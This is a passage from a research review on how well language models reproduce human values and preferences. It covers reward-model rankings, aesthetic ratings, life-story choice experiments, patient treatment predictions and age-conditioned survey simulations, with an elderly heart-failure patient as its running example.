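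The wording of the question may explain more. A visitor choosing between breathing and sliced bread will probably consider which one they could do without. But reward models learn to score replies, and "breathing" is an odd reply to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers tried two other wordings, but both still asked for a single winner. Giving the reward models the same pairs that people saw would test this explanation.

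Training against harmful answers is another likely cause. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among people but 5,913th among the models. Sex is as bodily as breathing, but Christian, Kirk and colleagues think it may rank low among the models because it appears in so many unsafe answers.

Their results for food also suggest that later training matters. When they put a similar question to Google's Gemma models before any training as assistants, "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the most likely answers. Neither word ranked near the top in the assistant versions or in the reward models. The models had learned from text that people love pizza, and later training moved them towards loftier answers. The reward models had not lost the information entirely, since one of them put "pizza" first when the researchers subtracted each word's score as "the worst thing ever" from its score as "the best thing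 ever".

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found differences between models that their lack of a body can't explain. They asked ten reward models 54 versions of the question. Those built on Meta's Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized, and the researchers also found it in the underlying models before preference training. It persisted when they trained both kinds of reward model on the same ratings.

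None of these models has a body, so the difference must come from how the companies built and pretrained them. This difference may matter more to the 84-year-old woman than the rank of "Breathing" does. If such leanings carry over into advice, one chatbot might emphasise her independence and another her family, even before either is trained on raters' comparisons of answers about old age.

### Judging beauty without a stomach

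People's judgments can come with physical sensations. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested whether models reproduce that connection. In an earlier study, 511 people had looked at photographs from a set of 347, rated how beautiful each one was, chosen the emotions it gave them, and clicked on a body outline to show where they felt something. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for similar ratings.

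The models judged beauty much as people did. Their scores were more than a point higher than people's on a nine-point scale, but they rose and fell with the human average. A model's rating was typically closer to a participant's than a second participant's was. The models also linked most emotions with beauty as people did, associating joy and satisfaction with beautiful pictures and disgust with ugly ones. There were exceptions, such as awe, which the models linked strongly with beauty and people did not.

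The models' answers about bodily sensations did not match people's. The more beautiful people found a photograph, the more they felt in the upper abdomen, and no other part of the body showed such a link. Most of the models' answers lacked this link, and their numbers for the hands and feet were instead lower for more beautiful photographs.

Abe and colleagues think that people find sensations inside the body hard to notice and put into words, so even a huge collection of text may contain little consistent information about them. This is plausible, though GPT-4 had earlier done almost as well as an individual person at rating which words go with inner sensations. Perhaps a model can learn from text that "hungry" describes a sensation inside the body, but not what someone feels in their stomach when they see a particular sunset.

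The mismatch may also have come from the method, since people clicked on a picture whereas the models had to give a number for each of seven body parts. Training may have interfered too. Abe and colleagues point out that an earlier set of Anthropic's principles included an instruction for Claude to prefer the response "least likely to imply that you have a body". A model with such training might answer badly about sensations that it could describe well in someone else. Such training at Anthropic would not by itself explain the results for the other companies' models.

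Whatever the cause, the models predicted how beautiful people would find a photograph but got the accompanying sensations wrong. This counts against inferring from homeostatic theories of value that a system with no body must misjudge what people like. But people have written about beautiful scenery for centuries, so success in this familiar case is little evidence of how well a model would predict someone's reaction to a new medical device.

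### From the meaning of words to what people want

Of all the word ratings, the one for how good or bad something is comes closest to a value, and GPT-4 scores 0.93 on it. The score is high partly because the words range from very bad to very good, so a model can get much of it by placing words like "murder" below words like "holiday". The woman of 84 faces a different kind of choice, between more years of life and living at home, both of which nearly everyone would call good.

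Suppose that people's ratings of a narrower set of words vary only a quarter as much as their ratings of the full list, while the model's errors stay the same size. If r is the correlation on the full list and u is the ratio of the two spreads, the correlation on the narrower set is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.93 and u is 0.25, r′ is about 0.53. This is only a rough guide, because GPT-4's score is a rank correlation and the formula is for ordinary correlations. But it shows that a model could be excellent at telling good things from bad and mediocre at ranking the good things.

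The ratings also cover one word at a time, so they don't measure how much of one good thing a person would give up for another. The Dutch public ranked health states in almost the same order as patients did, but differed from them on how many years of life to give up for better health. A model could likewise rank things much as people do but misjudge the trade-offs between them, and word ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake.

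Another limitation is the raters' age, which averaged 21.7 in the Glasgow Norms and 34.9 in the Lancaster Norms. A 35-year-old rating "stairs" will probably think of legs, while a woman with heart failure may think first of her breath and of the landing where she has to sit down. A model that matched the Lancaster ratings perfectly would have learned what stairs are like for the 35-year-old. To test whether models understand an old or sick body, researchers would need to collect the same ratings from people in their eighties, some with heart failure, and compare the models' ratings with theirs.

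## Choice experiments over life stories and treatments

Choice experiments can measure the trade-offs that word ratings miss. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked about 3,000 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose between short biographies of invented people. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn from text what people want from life.

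In *Living Large or Long*, the public registration of the human survey, Chandra and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how much income people would give up to live longer. Governments need this figure when they weigh up speed limits or environmental standards. Researchers usually estimate it from the extra pay workers get for a tiny added risk of being killed at work, but people who take dangerous jobs aren't typical, and most people judge tiny risks badly. Chandra and colleagues proposed having people choose between finished lives instead, so that nobody has to weigh up a very small probability.

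### The stories

The researchers published a sample pair of lives that they did not use in the experiment. In one, a married pastor with a household income of $124,000 loves mountain biking, goes through a failed adoption and dies of pancreatic cancer at 79. In the other, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries, earns $83,000 and dies of meningitis at 73. The question is "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

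A research assistant had written 28 such stories by early November 2022, before language models were widely available. Each time the survey used a story, a computer drew new details for it. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and income could be up to a third above or below the norm for the occupation. The year of death fell between 2000 and 2019 and, together with the age at death, determined the year of birth. In a quarter of pairs, one story gained a sentence about hardship at work, and in a separately chosen quarter, one gained a sentence about good health before the final illness. Because the same person might die at 64 in one version and at 88 in another, the researchers could work out how much people valued the extra years.

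The respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, and answered in spring 2025. Everyone chose one life from each of six pairs, and many returned about four weeks later for six more pairs, one of which was a repeat. Abdel Haq and colleagues dropped anyone who rushed or failed checks meant to catch answers written by AI. This left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, whom they weighted to resemble American adults.

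GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs after a prompt telling it that it was an adult American. In one version, called direct choice, it could answer only with a letter, and in the other it reasoned first. The test took place before the survey results were public, so the model can't have been trained on them. It may well have been trained on older estimates based on dangerous jobs, but those don't cover whether people would rather be the pastor or the musician.

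The experiment is based on what Abdel Haq and colleagues call the revelation conjecture, that a suitably prompted model's choices carry statistical information about people's preferences. In the weakest version, estimates from the model are only related to estimates from people, while in the strongest the two are equal apart from sampling error. The conjecture does not require the model to understand or care about anything, so it concerns whether a model knows people's values, not whether it weights or holds them.

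The random details help address the concern that GPT-5.4 might simply pick the life that sounds nicer, because two versions of a story can be identical except for the income and the dates.

### How often the model sides with the majority

People chose each story about half the time, so every correlation in this experiment is the share of cases in which two answers agree minus the share in which they differ.

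| Two answers to the same pair of stories | Correlation | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.217 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, direct choice | 0.326 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.356 | 68% |
| The same person about four weeks later | 0.489 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice, direct choice | 0.832 | 92% |

GPT-5.4's choice thus predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the other person was saying what he wanted for himself, not trying to predict anyone, and people's answers are erratic. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore use a small mathematical model to separate random answers, real disagreement between people, and GPT-5.4's knowledge of what most people prefer.

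They begin with random answers. Suppose that people answer from their real preference some of the time and otherwise pick at random. Someone's two answers to the same question can match by more than luck only if both are real, so the correlation between them is the square of the share of real answers:

share of real answers = √0.489 ≈ 0.70 for people, and √0.832 ≈ 0.91 for GPT-5.4

On this account people answer at random about 30% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 9%.

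Next comes disagreement. Let q be the share of people who really prefer the first life in a pair. Two different people then agree to the following extent:

0.217 = 0.489 × average of (2q − 1)²

The average is therefore about 0.44. To estimate the typical size of a majority from this, the researchers have to assume how q varies from pair to pair. They use a standard curve, the symmetric beta distribution. In the version that fits the data, most pairs have a clear favourite, and on average about 80% of people really prefer one life and 20% the other, a lead of 0.59.

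The last step compares GPT-5.4 with people. Suppose that it correctly infers the majority's preference with probability λ and otherwise tosses a coin. Its correlation with a random person should then be λ times the three quantities already found:

0.326 = λ × 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59, so λ ≈ 0.86

After reasoning, the figure is 0.92. These figures exclude matches expected by chance. A random choice would match the majority half the time, so with λ at 0.86 the model's underlying choice would match the majority in about 93% of pairs.

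But the estimate is rough. Its standard error is 0.118, and its 95% range, from about 63% to more than 100%, doesn't rule out that GPT-5.4 always infers the majority's preference. Most of the uncertainty comes from the correlation between two people, estimated at 0.217. If the true correlation were 0.26, λ would fall to about 77%, and if it were 0.174, λ would rise to about 98%. Both values are within one standard error of the estimate. The calculation also assumes that GPT-5.4 is equally good at close calls and easy ones. If it gets mostly the easy ones right, which seems likely, its average accuracy over all pairs is lower than λ suggests.

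By the same numbers, a forecaster who always knew the majority's preference, but nothing about the individual, would match 71% of people's answers. GPT-5.4 is close to that limit, at 66% to 68%. A forecaster who knew each person's own real preference would match 85%, so an adviser could gain up to 14 percentage points by knowing the person as well as the public.

### What a longer life is worth

Picking the more popular life is easier than working out how much income people would give up for a longer one. To estimate such trade-offs, Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted an equation in which the chance of choosing a story depends on how the two lives differ in income, length, work hardship, health and year of birth, plus a constant for each of the 28 stories. They then divided each effect by the effect of income:

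value of an attribute = effect of the attribute / effect of log income

Dividing in this way removes the influence of random answers. If a fifth of respondents choose at random, every effect shrinks by a fifth and the ratio stays the same.

The constant for each story captures everything the computer did not vary, such as the marriage, the friendships, the career and the way the person died. A constant of 0.5 means that people liked a story as much as an average one with about 65% more income. The researchers plotted GPT-5.4's 28 constants against people's. When the model chose directly, the slope was 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.2, and people's constants accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's. When it reasoned first, the slope was 1.28 and the share was 58%. Neither slope differed significantly from 1.

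This may be the study's most impressive result on the question of lived experience. The stories describe whole lives, with families, jobs and disappointments, and a model that has had none of these valued the lives much as people did. But 28 stories are too few to show which parts of a life affected the values most, so the model might be right about marriage and wrong about illness, or the reverse.

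GPT-5.4 did less well on length of life. In direct choice, it responded 1.84 times as strongly as people did to a longer life and 1.27 times as strongly to a higher income. Relative to income, it therefore valued longevity 44% more than people did (calculated from unrounded figures). The 95% range runs from roughly 2% below the human level to 91% above it, so this difference could be due to chance. After reasoning, the model valued longevity 126% more than people did, and the 95% range excludes equality. For work hardship, the other attribute with precise enough human data, the model gave 32% less weight than people did in direct choice and 75% more after reasoning, but neither difference was significant.

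Reasoning therefore made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which life a person would pick and worse at estimating how much people value a longer one. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention to whatever stands out in a story, while trade-offs between things that are always present depend more on intuition and feeling. In the reasoning samples they published, GPT-5.4 does tend to list the two incomes and ages at death.

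Not all language models overvalue long life. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o valued it 5% less than people did, GPT-4.1 31% less and o3 42% more. But an adviser that overvalues it as GPT-5.4 does could serve the woman of 84 poorly. Frail people in South London rated extending life as important less often than any other aim, so a model that values it more than the general public does may be even further from the values of patients like her. The experiment can't confirm this because it compared years of life with income, not with independence.

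The experiment provides little evidence about health, the attribute for which living with illness should matter most. GPT-5.4 responded about four times as strongly as people did to the sentence on good health, but the human response was too weak and uncertain for that ratio to mean much. Many of the health sentences were also easy to overlook. The one in the musician's story, for example, mentions only that she took care of herself on the road and was seldom ill.

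People tended to choose the story they saw first, while GPT-5.4 in direct choice favoured the second, with a bias about five times as strong. The estimates correct for these order effects, which are unrelated to values, but a user who asks a chatbot to compare two options gets no such correction.

### Telling the model who is choosing

GPT-5.4 might have closed some of the gap between 71% and 85% if the prompt had included more information about each respondent. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested this by rerunning the experiment with the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children in the prompt. A further run also included the respondent's answers to eight attitude questions, including how important a long life was to them and whether they would rather die than live with debilitating pain.

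Describing the respondent to the model made almost no difference to how well its choices matched the respondent's own. When the model chose directly, the correlation rose from 0.326 to 0.330 with the personal details and to 0.356 with the attitudes as well. When it reasoned first, the correlation rose from 0.356 to 0.360 with the personal details, then fell to 0.331 with the attitudes added. The descriptions changed the model's choices more than asking the same question twice did, but didn't bring them closer to those of the person described.

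Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that many of the texts a model learns from reveal little or nothing about their writers, so the model may never learn which kinds of people want which kinds of life. Another possibility is that age and family status are only weakly related to these choices, in which case no adviser could have made much use of them. This explanation is less convincing for the respondents' attitudes, several of which bear directly on a choice between a longer life and a richer one. An equation fitted to the respondents' own choices, using the same facts about them, would show how much those facts help predict the choices.

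The result also counts against the researchers' suggestion that models could recover the preferences of people who left writing behind but can no longer answer a survey, such as earlier generations. A model would need to connect preferences with the kind of person who held them, and GPT-5.4 did this poorly with living respondents. Other studies have tested age prompts on a much wider range of questions.

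### Lives seen from outside

The experiment's main weakness as evidence on lived experience is that the respondents hadn't lived these lives either. Each read two biographies and imagined which one they would like, typically in a little over two minutes. Hardly anyone who takes an online survey is near the end of life, and even after weighting, 35% of the sample were over 52, compared with 42% of American adults. A 35-year-old man who prefers dying at 88 to dying at 73 is guessing what 15 years of life will be like decades from now.

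GPT-5.4 was therefore matching what people imagine they would want, so a perfect match would reproduce any mistakes they make in imagining it. Patients and the public can differ over how many years of life they would trade for better health, and this experiment doesn't show whose answers the model would match. Abdel Haq and colleagues write that they can't yet be certain whether models recover preferences or copy people's biases.

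Many respondents had presumably been married, worked in stressful jobs or watched a parent die, and these experiences must have influenced their choices. If such experiences taught people values that text doesn't convey, GPT-5.4 should have had trouble predicting the majority's choices, but it had very little. The study is therefore evidence against the strongest claim, that text leaves out most of what people learn about life by living it. It doesn't settle whether text leaves out what people learn late in life or during serious illness, since few respondents had experienced either.

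A more direct test would use the same stories with people over 80, or with people who had lived through what the stories describe, such as widows and cancer patients. If GPT-5.4 matched the majority of 40-year-olds but not the majority of 84-year-olds, that would be evidence of a gap. Even then, participants would be comparing finished lives that begin in Knoxville and end at 73 or 79, while the woman with heart failure is already 84 and is deciding about her next two years.

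### Other models and other goods

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models, and two of the smaller ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, did noticeably worse than the rest. Differences between companies may matter more. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine openly available models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models disagreed widely, even about which options were most popular. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt. Another company's model might therefore value the 28 lives quite differently.

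Models' choices can also be coherent and still be far from people's. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI an existing survey about a tax for cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for the tax, which varied from $20 to $3,000 a year. One older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended voting yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a family earning $75,000.

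The advice of the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, followed a sensible pattern. They recommended the tax less often as it rose, and supported paying more for larger improvements and for water near home. But their advice implied values about four and six times as high as those of real households. For a modest improvement in the local water, people would pay $316 a year on average, while the two models' advice implied $1,155 and $1,623. As Alexander and Kling put it, passing such tests shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct, since a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income.

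It isn't clear why GPT-5.4 came so close to people on whole lives when these models were so far off on clean water. One possible reason is that people often write about marriages, careers and early deaths, but rarely about what they would pay to improve a river by one grade. The models' roles also differed, since GPT-5.4 played an American choosing for herself and the others advised someone else. If the role explains the gap, success in the life-story experiment is weaker evidence about the advice a chatbot gives. Reasoning affected the clean-water answers too. In an earlier round that asked for the highest acceptable tax, two older models gave answers more than twice as high when they could reason first.

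### Predicting patients' choices between treatments

An experiment on cancer treatment comes closer to lived experience, because its preferences came from people who had been ill. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (*Value in Health*, 2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient.

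The 50 patients in the test were synthetic. The researchers generated them from the real answers of people with a history of cancer, and each synthetic patient had answers to 48 questions. The real answers probably came from *Quantifying Value of Hope*, an earlier experiment with closely matching questions, in which 200 people with cancer or a history of it answered ten questions each. With synthetic patients, researchers can get answers to far more questions than a sick person would put up with. But those answers can't reveal a reason that the original questions left out, such as a patient not wanting to lose her hair before a wedding.

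Given a patient's answers to 28 questions, GPT-4 predicted the answers to the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was only 53% with five sample answers and 64% with ten. It did better when the two treatments in a question differed more obviously.

GPT-4's score of 53% without examples is more informative than its 70% with them. Someone with a good general idea of what cancer patients want should beat a coin toss without seeing examples, so GPT-4 seems to have learned most of what it knew about these patients from the examples and not from its training. The low score may have other causes. Choice experiments often pair closely matched options, so the questions may simply have been hard, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Running the same test on a current model without examples would be an easy way to find out how much models learn from text about the trade-offs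 cancer patients make.

In a second experiment by the same team, reported in the May 2026 conference abstract *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 605 synthetic kidney patients with different preferences. Each patient chose between kidneys that differed in how soon they were available and how well or how long they might work. GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. GPT-4 could learn little about a person from one choice, so it probably relied on general assumptions, for instance that more years with a working kidney are better. The 75.5% is higher than the 53% in the first experiment, but the two scores come from different questions. Both are hard to judge because neither abstract gives the score for always guessing the more popular option.

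Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy in the cancer study as comparable to that of relatives and other surrogates. Surrogates average about 68%, which is a weak standard. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that was the same for every patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Unlike GPT-4, the surrogates also had no list of 28 similar choices by the same patient. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues drew on, surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate.

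Such a list is close to an ideal source for a model. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of plans to predict patients' wishes from their own writing, argues that producing text like a patient's is a different task from predicting her medical choices. It accepts that the prediction should work when her writing contains statements relevant to the decision, and 28 earlier choices between treatments are relevant. The 84-year-old woman has told her chatbot only about her diagnosis and the operation. To give it even ten sample choices, she would have to answer ten questions about which trade-offs she would accept, and by then she might not need the prediction.

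## Survey comparisons between model answers and age groups

The life-story experiment couldn't show whether GPT-5.4 predicts the young better than the old. Large opinion surveys allow that comparison because thousands of people of every age answer the same questions. Researchers can ask a model these questions without mentioning anybody, to get its default answer, or tell it to answer as a person of a certain age, to create a simulated respondent.

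### Default answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published an influential comparison of the first kind in 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Miranda and Balbi (2025) explain in *Simulating Public Opinion* that the team asked models poll questions without giving them a role, then compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The 1,498 questions came from Pew surveys, according to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). The team measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the model's pattern of answers into the group's. If a tenth of the answers had to move by one step, for example, the distance would be 0.1 steps.

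Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) report in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* that adults aged 65 or over were among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst. Telling a model which group to speak for improved the match slightly, but Santurkar and colleagues did not try this with age groups.

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) studied age in more detail in *The Generation Gap*. They used the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, in which about 94,000 people answered questions in 13 categories, such as religion, security, migration and happiness. They put 249 of the questions to six models, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and the small open model Vicuna. Since slight changes in wording can alter a model's answer, they asked each question in eight formats and averaged the results. Answers to 56% of the questions were inconsistent across formats, although most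 of the answers to a question usually fell on the same option or the ones next to it.

For each category, Liu, Maturi and colleagues condensed the answers into three numbers. Every model and every age group in every country thus became a point in a three-dimensional space, and the distance between two points showed how much they disagreed. Within each country, they ranked six age groups by their distance from the model, with rank 1 for the closest, and fitted a straight line:

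rank of group i ≈ β + α × i, where i runs from 1 (ages 18 to 24) to 6 (65 and over)

The slope α, called the trend coefficient, is 1 if the model is closest to the youngest group and further from each successively older group, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the ranks have no trend with age.

In the United States, the models generally leaned towards the young, with exceptions in categories such as happiness and well-being. The pattern in China was similar, but the lean was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Liu, Maturi and colleagues leave the reason to future research. Of their 78 coefficients for the United States, one for each model in each category, 46 differed from zero at a lenient 10% threshold, including any that leaned towards the old. The tests probably overstate the evidence, because neighbouring age groups tend to give similar answers and their ranks can therefore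 fall into order by chance.

The trend coefficient also ignores how large the differences are. Suppose people rate the importance of religion from 0 to 100, and the averages of the six age groups rise in steps of 2 from 50 among the youngest to 60 among the oldest. A model that answers 48 is 2 points from the youngest group and 12 from the oldest, while one that answers 5 is 45 and 55 points away. Both have a trend coefficient of 1, but only the first model's answer is close to that of young people.

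Some of the models' answers were far from those of every age group. Liu, Maturi and colleagues suspect that preference training drives models to extreme positions, such as extreme atheism. If young people in a country are less religious than old people, an extremely secular model will count as leaning young even if hardly anyone of any age agrees with it. This could also explain why the models leaned young less strongly in Ethiopia and Nigeria, if young and old people there differ less on such questions, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

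All six models are now obsolete, and reruns of the age comparison on newer models are hard to find. The closest study is *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 106 models 150,000 queries each, based on the World Values Survey and set in scenarios that varied things such as economic pressure and social norms. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

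Zhang and colleagues did not divide people by age, so their results allow only an indirect comparison. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on stimulation, the value placed on novelty and excitement. Older people tend to care less about stimulation, so these models are probably closer to the young on that value. But conformity, which older people tend to value more, was also among the top three values for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it would be too simple to describe these models' values as young overall.

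*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested even newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on ten World Values Survey indicators in 40 countries. The models were better at placing countries by their values than at tracking how those values had changed. The study did not compare age groups either, but people now aged 84 grew up before many of these changes, so a model that gets the changes wrong may also misjudge how generations differ.

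### Asking a model to be old

The values of different age groups overlap so much that a model told only a person's age should shift its answers slightly and keep most of their variety. Many models instead shift their answers on the wrong questions and lose much of the variety.

Liu, Maturi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling ChatGPT to suppose it was from the United States and in a given age range. In eight of the 13 categories, this brought its answers no closer to those of that age group. It did help with some questions. For example, ChatGPT reported listening to radio news more often when it answered as an older person, as older Americans do. But the researchers warn against applying such averages to individuals, since many older people get their news from social media.

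More detailed descriptions have not reliably solved the problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) gave two open models descriptions of American participants in the World Values Survey and compared more than 70,000 answers. The descriptions produced no clear overall gain. Results for most questions hardly changed, but there were larger distortions for a few questions and for groups with few members in the survey. In the life-story experiment, too, adding the respondent's age and family details made almost no difference.

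In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 real Singaporeans, describing each person with 14 facts, including age, religion, education and number of children. On 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the simulated averages were typically about 0.4 standard deviations from the real ones. The simulated people gave the same answer as their real counterparts only about 40% of the time, and their answers varied less than the real ones. On a scale where 1 means "never justifiable", real Singaporeans rated cheating on state benefits 2.5 on average. The simulated average was 1.0, so practically every simulated person chose "never justifiable". Lam and colleagues also cite a Singaporean study by Tan and others (2026), in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people.

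In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), when researchers gave the model only demographic facts, its simulated people's answers about retirement and money clustered around typical responses. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points to a related weakness in simulations of the European Social Survey. A model may estimate what Poles think in general fairly well but still be poor at predicting how individual Poles differ.

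The strongest evidence that age prompts can mislead comes from *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models that accept images on 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. In an earlier project, 822 people had each rated some of these photographs, either for how pleasant they were or for how strongly they stirred the viewer. The models rated every photograph four times, once with no age given and once each as a young, middle-aged and older adult.

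When the prompt gave no age, the models' ratings of how pleasant the pictures were agreed closely with the average person's, with a typical correlation of 0.89. When answering as older adults, 16 of the 17 models rated the pictures less pleasant on average than when answering as young adults. Real older adults, if anything, rated them slightly more pleasant than young adults did. Adding an age to the prompt made seven models worse at predicting the ratings of people over 60 and made none better.

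The models did worst on 54 pictures that people found pleasant but that the collection marks as sensitive, mostly nudes and erotic scenes. On a seven-point scale, people aged 60 or over rated them 0.44 points higher than young people did, while the models rated them 0.85 points lower when playing an older adult. Every model got the direction of the age difference wrong, though the size of the human difference is uncertain because only 25 people over 60 had rated pictures for pleasantness.

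Ridoy and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict which pictures young and old people rate differently. Much of the human age difference depends on how pleasant a picture is, so they removed that part before comparing. The remaining correlations between models and people ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. Because each picture had few raters, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.6. The models' age differences correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.43 on average, so the models seem to represent old age in a similar way that doesn't come from how older people rate pictures.

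The models' descriptions suggest what they associate with old age. When the models played an older adult, the share of descriptions using words about memory rose from 4% to 32%, and the share using words about vulnerability rose from 11% to 21%. The share using words about excitement fell from 16% to 6%. Telling a model that it was retired, without stating an age, had much the same effect. In one family of models, the larger versions changed their ratings far more in response to the age prompt than the smallest did, but were not clearly more accurate. An instruction to avoid age stereotypes did not improve accuracy in the one model tested.

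### Loneliness in four countries

Li and colleagues tested age prompts on loneliness, where survey results contradict a common stereotype. In the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over, although many people associate loneliness with old age. The survey asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever or never", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often", so the total runs from 3 to 9. Li and colleagues used data from 1,720 people in these two age groups in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, whom the survey had recruited at random rather than from volunteers. The averages were between 5.0 and 5.4 for the younger group and between 3.9 and 4.3 for the older one.

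Li and colleagues tested Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the role-play version, the model answered the three questions as one adult in a given country and age group in late 2022. The second version left out only the age. In the third, direct estimation, the model estimated the proportion of the age group with each total from 3 to 9. They used three wordings of every prompt and asked for 50 answers to each wording, 9,000 in all.

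The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's. A negative number means that younger people are lonelier.

| Country | Survey | Mistral, role-play | Mistral, direct | Terra, role-play | Terra, direct | DeepSeek, role-play | DeepSeek, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.37 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | +0.05 | +0.65 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.31 |
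| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | −0.14 | +0.39 | −0.59 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.23 |

In role-play, Mistral portrayed older people as clearly lonelier than younger ones in three countries, and Terra did so in two. These results held under all three wordings. This was mainly because both models overstated older people's loneliness. In Italy, the older group's real average was 4.2, but both models put it at about 6. Their averages for younger people were within about half a point of the real ones in every country.

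DeepSeek ranked younger and older people correctly by loneliness in every country, partly by luck. In France, it underestimated the loneliness of both groups by 0.7 points, so the errors cancelled out in the comparison. A few of its answers as an older person were unusable, and leaving them out may have biased its average because several indicated little loneliness.

Stating an age did not reliably improve accuracy. Compared with leaving it out, stating an age made Mistral's averages less accurate in all four countries and DeepSeek's more accurate in all four. For Terra, it improved accuracy in Sweden, reduced it in France and Poland, and made almost no difference in Italy.

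Terra's answers also depended heavily on wording and on the order of the answer options. In its answers for Sweden, the younger group was 1.7 points lonelier than the older group under one wording and 0.9 points less lonely under another. In a small check for France, reversing the order of the answer options changed the gap between the age groups from +0.5 to −1.7. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common ways of describing a simulated person and warns that the choice may affect the results.

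Assumptions about loneliness can affect advice, even though loneliness is a condition and not a value. If the 84-year-old woman asks about her operation and the chatbot assumes she is lonely, it may present the company in a nursing home as an advantage when she doesn't want it. The survey doesn't show how lonely someone her age is likely to be, because it groups people her age with 65-year-olds. Li and colleagues mention a German study that found more loneliness among young adults and the oldest old. Mistral's portrayal of older people as lonely might therefore be less wrong for her than for someone who has just retired.

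### Knowing about a group and playing a member

When Terra estimated the proportions directly, its gaps in France and Italy were within 0.05 points of the survey's. The gap was off by 1.5 points when it played an older Italian. Terra therefore seems to have had information about how lonely older Italians were but not to have used it in the role. Researchers using only role-play would have concluded that it lacked this information.

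The same explanation doesn't fit the other two models. Mistral's direct estimates were better than its role-play in every country, but they showed almost no difference between young and old, so Mistral probably hadn't learned the gap. For DeepSeek, direct estimation gave more accurate averages for the two groups but a less accurate gap between them.

Terra may also have reproduced the result from its training data instead of inferring it. The survey took place in 2022, and Li and colleagues don't know whether the models were trained on reports about it. Doudkin (2026) makes a related objection in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. A model can reproduce a survey's published totals by estimating them for the whole population, so a match does not show that it has simulated individual people. Recalling a fact about older Italians would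 still be useful for a chatbot, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could predict something nobody had measured.

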